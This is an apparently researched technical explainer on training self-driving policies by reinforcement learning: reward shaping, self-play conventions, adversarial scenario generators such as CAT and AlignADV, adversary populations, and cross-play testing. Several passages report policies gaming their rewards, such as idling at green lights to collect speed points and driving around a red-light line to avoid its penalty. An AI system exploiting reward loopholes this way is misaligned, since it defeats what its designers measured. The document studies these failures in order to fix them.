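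### Which equilibrium, and against whom

Preserving the equilibria doesn't determine which of them the agents will learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small game for two agents. The first agent picks either a safe branch worth 9 points or a risky branch, where both agents then choose action a or b. Matching yields 10 points, and failing to match yields −10. The three kinds of equilibrium are the safe branch, matching on a, and matching on b.

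Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of cases. They always learned to match when the shaping potential rose towards the matching outcome. When it rose towards the mismatch, they never learned to match and settled for the safe 9 points. Neither potential made the agents settle on a mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. But they did learn to mismatch when the researchers gave them a plain bonus for reaching it, rather than a potential-based one.

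The game also shows why an equilibrium does not guarantee safety against other opponents. An agent that has learned to choose action *a* scores 10 with a partner who also chooses *a*, but −10 with a new partner from a pair that learned to match on *b*. Both pairs had reached an equilibrium, and shaping had preserved both equilibria.

Self-play in traffic can produce conventions of this kind. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 junction encounters between two copies of their policy, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rule. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies can safely ignore the rule because they share the same habits, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

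The reward had no penalty for failing to yield because the researchers had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded at a line. They looked instead at what self-play would produce without one. This is an example of the missing outcomes described in the list of sanity checks, and it has no easy fix.

### A complex reward and a simple one

Shaping can also interfere with the optimiser. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a heavily shaped reward with a much simpler one in the CARLA driving simulator. Its benchmark has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards, such as another car running a red light. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced for every infraction.

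The shaped reward comes from an earlier system, Roach. Hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and orientation at each step, and the car earns points for being close to them. The researchers used PPO to train policies on each reward, first with mini-batches of 256 recorded steps and then with 1,024. Each driving score below is an average over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
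|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 | 2 |
| Simple | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with small mini-batches. With large ones, the policies trained on the Roach reward got stuck standing still on many routes. A stationary car loses the points for speed but keeps those for position and orientation, which it risks losing when it first tries to drive. By the end of training, the policies had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help a policy stop behaving this way. A comparison of the two rewards only at the usual mini-batch size of 256 would have favored the Roach reward.

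The hints also created a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a car that stands still collects the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red, when they could collect the full reward again without risking a collision. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down on approaching a green light. In one example, a car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up again after passing it.

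The simple reward pays for progress along the route and for nothing else. At each step it equals

r = RC · (p₁ · p₂ · …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 unless the car breaks a particular rule. The speeding factor, for example, falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Another factor drops to 0.5 if a one-second forecast shows the car overlapping with something else. A car that is 4 km/h over the limit and has a forecast overlap earns 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of the normal reward for its progress. A collision ends the episode, so the car can't earn the reward for the rest of the route, and T subtracts one more point.

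Multiplying the terms removes the incentive to stay stopped at the lights, because a stationary car has an RC of zero and so earns nothing, however well positioned it is. Adding the terms, as Roach does, lets a car make up for a lack of progress with points for something else. A car can also earn at most 100 points per route, so it gains nothing by repeating a manoeuvre.

This reward still fails Knox and colleagues' first test, because crashing halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that a beginner doesn't lose points for starting to drive. They point out that the best possible policy under this reward finishes the route without an infraction and also gets the best possible driving score. But a reward that is highest for the perfect policy can still rank imperfect policies in the wrong order, and every policy trained so far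 is imperfect.

The researchers had to add a survival bonus for the nuPlan benchmark. Its episodes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, so a car that had finished lost nothing by crashing, and the policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. The researchers therefore multiplied the original reward by 0.4 and added 60 points, spread evenly over the episode, for as long as the car stayed out of trouble. Staying parked for the full 15 seconds now scores 60, while completing half the route and crashing halfway through the episode scores just under 50. This correctly ranks parking above such a crash, but the risk tolerance remains high, because driving scores more on average than parking even if only 21% of trips succeed and the rest end in that kind of crash.

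Jaeger and colleagues then trained on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as before, and raised the driving score to 64. Their reproduction of Roach with its original settings scored 22, and a planner with hand-written rules for the staged hazards scored 73. The final model also had a wider field of view and other changes, so its 42-point lead over Roach doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. The comparison in the table is the clearest evidence of that effect.

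That comparison doesn't show which reward is best for every simulator. On nuPlan, the researchers got their best scores after adding separate reward terms for comfort, speed and time to collision, and doubling the amount of training. Cars there start at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so a policy can't learn to never move off. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same additive reward made driving worse.

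### A way around the red light

The reward in Tartu also had a loophole. A traffic light in that simulator is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for crossing the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to swing into that lane, go around the line and drive through the junction on red without a penalty.

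Sisask and colleagues discovered this after their policy committed many red-light violations in CARLA. Of the 110 they inspected, about 84% had a harmless-looking cause. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but their own simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car had driven around the line.

In both groups the policy was avoiding the penalty it had trained with. Counting penalties in the Tartu simulator would have missed these violations, because the test would have contained the same mistake as the reward. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses.

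A policy won't necessarily find a loophole in its reward. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had modelled traffic lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way, yet the GigaFlow policy ran very few red lights. Nobody has explained the difference. A developer who sees no sign of a loophole in one training run therefore can't assume the next run will also avoid it.

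### Forcing a merge

Even a reward without loopholes can lead to many crashes if the opponents change. Suppose a car on a slip road can wait for a large gap, which scores 0, or force its way into a small one. If the driver behind yields, forcing in gains 1 point for the time saved. If the driver doesn't yield, the cars collide and the ego car loses 100 points. When a fraction q of drivers fail to yield, the expected score for forcing in is

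(1 − q) · 1 − q · 100 = 1 − 101q

This is positive as long as q is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose the drivers in training fail to yield once in 1,000 merges. Forcing in then scores about 0.9 on average, so a policy that maximises the reward will always force in and will crash in 0.1% of merges.

If the same policy meets drivers who fail to yield in 5% of merges, forcing in scores about −4, and waiting would be much better. But if the policy can't tell these drivers from the ones it trained with, it still forces in. It then crashes in 5% of merges, 50 times as often as in training. The optimiser found the best policy for the drivers it trained with, and waiting would have scored higher under the same reward if those drivers had behaved like the new ones.

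Potential-based shaping would not help, since it adds the same constant to waiting and to forcing in. A crash penalty above 999 points would make waiting the better choice even among the training drivers, and a policy that learns to wait will be safe among the new drivers too. But if the training drivers fail to yield only once in 10,000 merges, forcing in becomes the better choice again, and the policy would crash 500 times as often after the change. Rare failures are also hard to learn from. In a batch of 1,000 forced merges with the original training drivers, there is a 37% chance that every driver yields, and such a batch contains no evidence that forcing in is dangerous, whatever the penalty.

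Discounting can penalize waiting even when the reward has no term for speed, as in the simple reward of Jaeger and colleagues, because it makes later progress worth less. They train with a γ of 0.99 and ten steps per second, so a three-second wait multiplies all the reward the car goes on to earn by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. A crash loses all of that reward. If we ignore the one-point collision penalty, forcing a merge scores more than waiting unless at least 26% of drivers fail to yield. The one-second forecast offsets much of this incentive to force a merge. A forced merge that fails the forecast halves the car's normal reward for the next 50 seconds, which is a larger loss than the one from waiting. In this situation, the forecast factor discourages close merges far more than the crash penalty does.

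A policy could do better by telling drivers apart, forcing its way in only when the car behind begins to slow down. There is some evidence that self-play doesn't teach this reliably. Sisask and colleagues report that their policies rely too much on other vehicles cooperating. In CARLA, their policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. It and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither moved, because the simulator's car had no rule for making room. In Waymax, where the other cars follow the IDM formula, 11% of the 56 failures they examined happened when the ego car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. A policy can learn which drivers won't make room only if it meets enough of them in training and they give the same advance signs as such drivers on the road.

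## Choosing training opponents and optimising against them

The developer also has to choose what controls the other cars in training. Besides using log replay, IDM traffic or self-play, the developer can script attacks by hand, generate them with a model of human driving, or train adversaries by reinforcement learning. The options differ in whether opponents react to the ego car during an episode and whether they change as the ego policy learns.

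| Training opponent | Reacts during an episode | Changes as the ego policy learns | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | No | No | Any response to the ego car |
| IDM traffic | Yes, by formula | No | Drivers who speed up to close a gap |
| Scripted attack | Rarely | No | Attacks that nobody wrote down |
| Generated path | No | Yes | Attackers who respond to an evasive move |
| Single learned adversary | Yes | Yes | Attacks other than its current one |
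| Self-play | Yes | Yes | Drivers with different conventions |
| Self-play with varied rewards | Yes | Yes | Styles that no setting of the reward produces |
| Self-play anchored to human data | Yes | Yes | Human behaviour too rare for the sample |
| Population of adversaries | Yes | Yes | Attacks outside the actions they may take |

The choice of opponents can decide which policy looks safest. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained some policies only against recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes where copies of themselves drove the other cars. The researchers' best self-play policies caused collisions in at least 0.6% of the scenes with recorded traffic. A developer who tested only with recorded traffic would therefore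 pick a policy that had trained on it.

Scripted attacks have a similar weakness. About 20% of the GigaFlow policy's infractions in the CARLA simulator involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not respond to evasive moves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could avoid these collisions only by drastically overfitting to that type of scene.

### Generating attacks with a model of human driving

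An adversary that can move a car anywhere can always cause a crash, for example by dropping it in front of the ego car without warning. A generator of useful attacks therefore has to solve a constrained problem:

max over τ of P(crash | τ, π), where τ must be plausible

Here τ is the opponent's path and π is the ego policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, replaced the yes-or-no test of plausibility with a probability. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. It starts from nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and repeats these steps:

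1. Pick a recorded scene at random, with one car in it as the attacker.
2. Show the first second to a network that forecasts human driving. The network proposes 32 paths for the attacker over the next eight seconds and gives each a probability Pᵢ.
3. Look up the ego car's five most recent drives through the same scene, and give each a weight Qⱼ according to how likely the policy was to drive that way.
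4. Check every path against every drive for a collision. If the two cars first touch at step k, the pair scores 0.99ᵏ. If they never touch, it scores 0.
5. Choose the path with the highest total, Pᵢ · Σⱼ Qⱼ · 0.99ᵏ, where the sum covers only the drives that the path would hit.
6. Run the scene with the attacker on that path, update the ego policy from the rewards, and store its new drive for next time.

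The factor 0.99ᵏ gives more weight to early collisions because forecasts get less reliable over time. A collision after 80 steps counts less than half as much as an immediate one.

CAT can choose a likelier path over a more dangerous one. Suppose one path has probability 0.30 and would hit one of the five stored drives, while another has probability 0.05 and would hit all five. If the drives have equal weight and we ignore the time factor, the first path scores 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the second scores 0.05, so CAT picks the first. Favouring likely paths keeps the attacks realistic, but the search doesn't give a worst case over all plausible drivers.

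The attacker also can't change its path once the episode starts, so an ego car that brakes earlier than it did in the stored drives may escape. Even so, a policy that Zhang and colleagues had trained and frozen crashed in 69% of 100 recorded scenes after CAT changed the attacker's path, up from 14% before the change. Choosing a path took about three seconds per scene, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method. That speed makes it practical to generate new attacks as the policy improves over thousands of training episodes.

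Zhang and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, both as recorded and with attacks from CAT.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
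| Attacks generated before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes in both tests, with almost no loss of progress in recorded traffic. Generating the attacks during training also worked better than generating them beforehand. But CAT computed the test attacks separately for each policy, so the policies faced different opponents. All of these opponents came from the generator that the last policy had trained with. The result is therefore a relative claim about attacks of this kind. In absolute terms, the best policy still crashed in more than a quarter of the attacked scenes.

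### Attacks that teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a car cuts in 10 metres ahead of the ego car while travelling 15 metres per second slower. Even if the ego car brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 14 metres to match the other car's speed without hitting it. If it has no room to swerve, it crashes whatever it does. Every action then leads to the same penalty, so the policy learns nothing about how to avoid a collision. It may learn to drive so slowly, or stay so far from other cars, that such situations seldom arise.

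A plausibility test doesn't solve this problem, because a path can be normal for the attacker and still leave the ego car no escape. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which a car from the next lane drives straight into the ego car's side. A generator scored only on causing crashes isn't penalised for producing such paths.

In the CAT experiment, the policy trained on hand-written attacks crashed less than the policy trained on recorded traffic, but it also completed about ten percentage points less of its route. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower completion to over-cautious driving, though too little practice in ordinary traffic could have the same effect. The policy uses the same network weights for ordinary and hostile traffic, so a long run of training on attacks can overwrite what it had learned about normal driving. The crash rate alone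 can hide both problems, since a car that barely moves has few chances to crash.

### A curriculum of survivable attacks

Mei and colleagues tried to keep the attacks dangerous but survivable. Their system, AlignADV, builds on CAT and first tests each proposed attack path against an expert driver, a set of hand-written rules that is given the exact future position of every car. If the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route, the path counts as solvable. They then pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene and fine-tune the generator to favour the solvable path in each pair, using direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models. When the expert fails on every path in a scene, they favour paths on which it gets further before crashing.

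Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96% to 99.9%. The attacks stayed about as close as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. The expert's success proves that a driver with perfect foresight could survive, but the ego policy has no access to the future and might still have no good way to choose the right action.

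The second part of AlignADV chooses which scenes the policy practises. It records the current policy's actions in 149 standard situations as a "behavioural fingerprint". A second network uses this fingerprint and information about a scene to predict the probability p that the policy will get through it. AlignADV then picks training scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up four times as often as one with 80%. This rule would be risky with an unrestricted generator, because scenes that no policy could survive would come up most often.

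The predictor is correct about 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it predicts failure with the highest confidence. The system updates its predictions every 25,000 steps. It also adds attacks gradually, so that from halfway through training at least nine in ten episodes contain one.

The researchers trained on 382 Waymo scenes and tested on another 98.

| Training | Crash rate, ordinary scenes | Crash rate, attacked scenes |
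|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable attacks, random scenes | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Mei and colleagues report a 26% relative reduction in the crash rate in ordinary scenes, from 15.95% to 11.80%, or about 12 crashes instead of 16 in 98 test scenes. In attacked scenes the relative reduction is only 12%, and the gap of 4.4 percentage points is not much larger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the new method). The comparison also depends on how well the baseline, CAT, performs in a given setup. Zhang and colleagues measured a crash rate of 13.4% for CAT on their own test scenes. Relative to that figure, the reduction in ordinary scenes would also be about 12%.

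The order of training scenes seems to matter. Choosing scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty, or by the policy's past results, gave about the same crash rate in ordinary scenes as choosing them at random. The full system also completed more of the route than any other in the experiment, 79% in ordinary scenes, so its lower crash rate didn't come from driving less. It doesn't seem to have lost the ability to drive in ordinary scenes, even though most of its later training episodes contained attacks.

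*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes an earlier form of self-play in which a teacher policy learns to create difficult but solvable scenes for another policy.

### Self-play with many driving styles

If every agent has the same reward, self-play produces a narrow range of drivers. GigaFlow gives agents random reward weights to prevent this. The network receives the weights and the type of road user as inputs, so it can drive a lorry cautiously or a car impatiently. Each agent sees its own weights but not those of others, so it has to learn to drive safely without knowing in advance whether, for example, the car behind will yield. After training, the developer chooses the weights for the policy to use on the road.

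This variety requires a lot of experience. GigaFlow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once and covers 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour, for less than five dollars per million kilometres. A full run contains more than a trillion recorded steps, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. Most of this driving is uneventful, and once the value network predicts it accurately, the estimated advantages are close to zero, so there is little to learn from it. GigaFlow therefore discards up to 80% of the recorded steps, which concentrates learning on surprising moments, much as AlignADV concentrates on scenes where the policy is likely to fail.

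However, random rewards vary only what the designers thought to include. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share one movement model and one way of generating goals. It proposes separate movement models, rewards and goals for each type of road user.

Training with varied drivers also doesn't prepare a policy for different vehicle physics if every training car handles the same way. Sisask and colleagues, who trained in a similar way in Tartu, randomly varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the policy's input. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls.

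### Half an hour of human driving

Copies of a policy can also learn conventions that no human follows, as at the Tartu junctions where cars on the main road gave way. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. To reduce it, the method rewards the policy for acting like a large model of human driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They first train a small network, the anchor, to copy recorded human drivers. Then they freeze it and train a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To PPO's usual loss they add a penalty, averaged over the situations that the policy meets:

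λ · Σₐ τ(a | o) · ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) )

In this formula, τ is the anchor, π is the policy, o is what the agent observes, a is an action and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the policy predicts the anchor's actions. It becomes very large if the policy almost never takes an action that the anchor often takes. But a policy that takes an action no human would take 10% of the time, and otherwise copies the anchor exactly, incurs a penalty of only about 0.1λ. The penalty therefore keeps the policy taking common human actions without ruling out others.

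Each policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers tested it on 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic. The first column counts all collisions, and the second counts only those the policy caused. The last column is the share of scenes in which the policy collided, left the road or didn't reach its goal in time.

| Human data for the anchor | Any collision | Collision it caused | Left the road | Any failure |
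|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving reduced the collisions it caused by two-thirds, but more than doubled how often the car left the road, so the total failure rate hardly changed. The case for the anchor is stronger if severity is considered, because about 50 of the 213 collisions that the policy caused without it involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of the 62 with it.

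The policy also became slower, taking 64 steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38. In the 200 most difficult scenes, anchored policies still did better than the others, but they caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. The recorded cars could not react, so these tests show only how well the policy fits in with human paths, not how human drivers would respond to it.

### When both sides learn

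The ego policy has a fixed objective when its opponent is fixed, but when the opponent also learns, each update to one policy changes the optimisation problem for the other. The two policies can keep adapting to each other indefinitely, in which case the policy that the developer ends up with depends on when training stops.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate this with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot can lean into either wind or walk carefully, with these invented scores:

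| Robot's choice | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 |

While the adversary blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and scores 10. The adversary then switches to the south, and the robot falls over and learns to lean south instead. The robot never learns to walk carefully this way, because leaning into the current wind always scores higher, even though careful walking is the only choice that guarantees a score of 6.

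A pure strategy is a single fixed policy, while a mixed strategy picks a policy at random. Training with one adversary looks for a pair of pure strategies, but in this game no such pair is stable. If the adversary instead chooses a direction by tossing a coin before each episode, leaning scores 5 on average and careful walking scores 6, so the robot learns to walk carefully. The general problem is therefore

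max over p of ( min over q of E[ h(θ, ω) ] )

where p and q are distributions over the robot's policies θ and the adversary's policies ω, and h is the robot's score.

The adversary must choose the wind's direction at random only once per episode. If it chose a new direction at every step, the gusts would roughly cancel out, and the robot would never have to cope with a strong, steady wind. Standard learning algorithms add randomness to each action, but Vinitsky and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as choosing randomly between persistent strategies.

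The example also shows why a high return during training can be a bad sign. The robot gets a return of 10 while it exploits a predictable wind, but only 6 once it has learned to walk safely. A developer who saved the policy with the highest return would save one that falls over when the wind changes.

In air hockey, too, a policy trained against one opponent can be weak against others. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained only against a fixed baseline player beat that player by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost to a self-play policy by 14.3 to 0.7. Adapting to one opponent had helped it do much better against the baseline than the self-play policy did, but had left it vulnerable to a player with a different style.

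### Training against a population of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training several adversaries at once. The adversaries start from different random weights, and each episode uses one chosen at random. It adds its own signals to the robot's motor commands, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. All the adversaries learn by PPO alongside the robot, and each receives the negative of the robot's reward. If the robot starts to specialise against one adversary, another can gain reward by attacking in a different way.

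The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries between runs. They arranged the results in a matrix, with each robot's score against its own adversary on the diagonal. Robots trained with one adversary scored well on the diagonal but very poorly against adversaries from other runs. A report on any single run would have given only the diagonal score. Robots trained with three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

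There are two reasons for caution. With three adversaries, each cell of the matrix is an average, which can hide a bad result against one of them. The adversaries might also have been weaker, since each received only part of the training. To check this, the researchers tested the robots without adversaries, under changed physics. These are the average rewards over ten training runs for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

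| Test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mass and friction | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Eight further changes to friction | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |

Training against one adversary slightly lowered the reward in the first test and nearly doubled it in the second, so the two tests could have led a developer to opposite conclusions about adversarial training. Training against three adversaries raised the reward in both. The robots in the last column had trained with random mass and friction drawn from the same ranges as the first test, which gave them an advantage in that test.

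The benefit was smaller for other robots. On the second test, Ant, a four-legged robot, scored 3206 with one adversary, 3203 with five and 2908 with none. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, five adversaries gave the best result, while training with random physics reduced the score on the first test from 5659 to 3864. That robot had learned to do well at low friction and did badly elsewhere.

Hopper's score on the second test was highest with three adversaries and roughly declined as more were added, up to the maximum of eleven. The researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary in a larger group learned from fewer episodes. They suspected that this explained the decline but didn't establish it. They also had no theoretical explanation for why populations helped.

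Later work has used populations in other forms. GigaFlow, which Vinitsky co-wrote, is in effect a population of driving styles within one network, and AlignADV keeps up to five attacks for each recorded scene. Other researchers have returned to the problem of persistent wind. *TCRL* (2026) trains policies against disturbances that are correlated from one step to the next, and reports reducing the cost of safety violations by a factor of up to 190 under these attacks. This is a relative claim about one kind of attack, and the remaining cost can't be worked out from the reduction alone.

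### Averages, limits and the worst few per cent

Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average score over the training opponents, whichever opponents they choose. In the earlier merging example, forcing in gains 1 point if the other driver yields and loses 100 if not, while waiting scores 0. If one driver in 1,000 is unyielding, the policy learns to force in every time.

A constrained objective sets a limit on crashes instead of a price:

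maximise the expected reward, with an expected crash rate of at most c

A common method penalises crashes, raising the penalty while the crash rate is above the limit and lowering it while the rate is below, so the developer only has to choose the limit. If the limit c is 0.05% in the merging example, the best policy forces in on half of its merges and waits on the rest. But this limit holds only for the training drivers. If 5% of drivers on the road fail to yield, the same policy crashes in 2.5% of merges, 50 times the limit.

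A tail-risk objective concentrates on the worst outcomes. For example, a developer could maximise the average score over the worst 5% of merges, a version of the conditional value at risk that Chow and colleagues studied. For a policy that always forces in, the worst 5% includes all the crashes, and its average is

(0.001 × (−100) + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ −1

Waiting now scores higher, and it remains the better choice as long as more than about one driver in 2,000 fails to yield. If only one in 10,000 fails to yield in training, the policy goes back to forcing its way in. The objective gives more weight to rare events in the training distribution, but it can't add any that are missing.

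Tail risk also adds no information beyond the crash rate if the only outcomes are crash and no crash. As long as crashes make up less than 5% of episodes, the average over the worst 5% is 20 times the crash rate, so both measures rank policies in the same order. Tail risk makes a difference when crashes vary in severity, or when the score also includes progress, as it does here.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe another use of the same measure. EPOpt trains a policy on the small share of simulated environments in which it does worst, and they suggest combining this with a population of adversaries by training only against the strongest ones. This should reduce the problem seen in Half-Cheetah with random physics, where good results at low friction offset bad ones elsewhere.

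### Safety limits against an adversary

A developer can require a limit to hold against every opponent in a class, not just the average training driver. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) also use merging as their example in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, while hesitation may encourage others to accelerate. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose safety score is at least b against every adversary in the class.

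The adversary that lowers the reward most may not be the one that breaks the safety limit. Suppose the safety score must be at least 8. A driver who blocks the gap gives the ego car a reward of 2 and a safety score of 10, while a driver who swerves gives it a reward of 8 and a safety score of 7. The usual method adds the reward to λ times the safety margin (here, the score minus 8) and trains a single adversary to minimise the total. If λ is 1, blocking gives 2 + 2 = 4 and swerving gives 8 − 1 = 7, so the adversary blocks and the ego car never trains against the swerve that breaks the limit.

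Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty only when the safety score is too low:

reward − λ · max(0, b − safety score)

With a large λ, such as 30, blocking gives 2 and swerving gives 8 − 30 = −22, so the adversary swerves. Once no adversary can break the limit, the penalty disappears and the adversary goes back to reducing the reward. A large λ in the usual method would also have made the adversary swerve, but it would then have kept rewarding the policy for being safer than required.

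The researchers tested their algorithm on two simple control tasks, against an adversary that disturbed the motion, and compared it with a version that had no safety limit. On CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the total distance from the centre had to stay below 30. The new algorithm kept within the limit and earned slightly more reward than the version without one, which exceeded 30 persistently after about 1,000 episodes. On Pendulum, where the task is to hold a pendulum upright, only the new algorithm stayed within the limit, but it earned less reward.

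They also prove that the average safety shortfall per episode tends to zero as training continues, under assumptions that include smooth dynamics and a learned model with reliable error estimates. They measure the shortfall against the adversary that the algorithm plays in each episode, not against every adversary in the class. The bound grows exponentially with episode length because small errors can multiply at every step. An error that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step grows more than 5,000-fold over 90 steps.

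## Testing against opponents the policy has not met

Every training method leaves out some kinds of opponent, and a test that draws its opponents from the same source misses them too. To learn how the finished policy handles other drivers, a developer has to test it against them. In some experiments, changing the opponents reverses which policy looks safer. In others, the ranking stays the same, but the failure rates or the causes of the crashes change.

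### Filling in the matrix

The test extends the cross-play matrix to opponents that played no part in training:

1. Before training, list the opponent types and set at least one aside. Nobody may use it to train a policy, tune the reward or decide when to stop training.
2. Train each policy several times from different random seeds, then freeze all the copies.
3. Prepare a set of test episodes for each opponent type, with the same starting scenes in every set.
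4. Run every policy in every set, and record both failures and progress.
5. Compare each policy's result against its own training type, on the diagonal of the matrix, with its results in the other columns.
6. Report the failure rate in every cell with an interval, as well as the differences between policies.

Developers often test a policy in new scenes but against the types of opponent it trained with, as Zhang and colleagues did in the CAT experiment. This shows whether the policy has memorised particular junctions, but not how it copes with a driver who behaves differently. Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs, which tests a policy against opponents from a new random seed but not of a new type, because the same algorithm produced all the adversaries and gave them the same powers.

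A policy may fail more often against a new opponent because that opponent is harder for every policy. Comparing it with the baseline helps separate this effect from specialisation. If the policy's failure rate rises by nine percentage points against the new opponent and the baseline's rises by eight, the increase is mostly due to the harder opponent. If the baseline's rate hardly changes, the policy had probably adapted to its training opponent.

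Using the same starting scenes for every policy also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose policy A fails in 60 of 1,000 episodes and policy B in 40. Let b be the number of episodes in which only A fails and c the number in which only B fails. The difference in failure rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If both policies fail in the same 35 episodes, b is 25 and c is 5. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.1. If the developer had used 1,000 separate episodes for each policy, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.9, because some of the difference could come from one policy getting harder scenes.

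This interval applies to two particular trained networks. Retraining B from another seed gives a different network with a different failure rate, so a claim about the training method must also account for variation between seeds, which can't be estimated from a thousand episodes of one network.

### Three generators of attacks

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) filled in a matrix of this kind in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They trained policies on 300 Waymo scenes and set aside another 70 for testing. One policy trained with recorded traffic only, one against CAT, one against attacks from hand-written rules, and one against SAGE, the researchers' own generator.

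The rule-based attacker mixes points from the ego car's future path with points from its own and follows a smooth curve through them, so that it cuts in or blocks the way. SAGE starts from the same forecasting network as CAT and fine-tunes two copies of it, one mainly to cause collisions and the other mainly to drive realistically. A weighted average of the two copies' parameters gives an attacker of intermediate aggressiveness. During training, SAGE raises both the aggressiveness of the attacks and the share of episodes that contain one.

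The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, with the spread that Nie and colleagues report.

| Training traffic | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23 ± 2 | 45.4 ± 5.1 | 46.1 ± 4.6 | 44 ± 6 |
| CAT | 18 ± 5 | 29.8 ± 5.0 | 38.9 ± 4.4 | 37 ± 4 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13 ± 0 | 34.8 ± 2.8 | 29.3 ± 4.3 | 33 ± 2 |
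| SAGE | 16 ± 5 | 30.7 ± 3.7 | 33.4 ± 3.8 | 31 ± 2 |

In each of the three attack columns, the policy that trained with that attacker has the lowest collision rate. Under CAT's attacks, the CAT-trained policy collides less often than the rule-trained one (29.8% against 34.8%), but under rule-based attacks it collides more often (38.9% against 29.3%).

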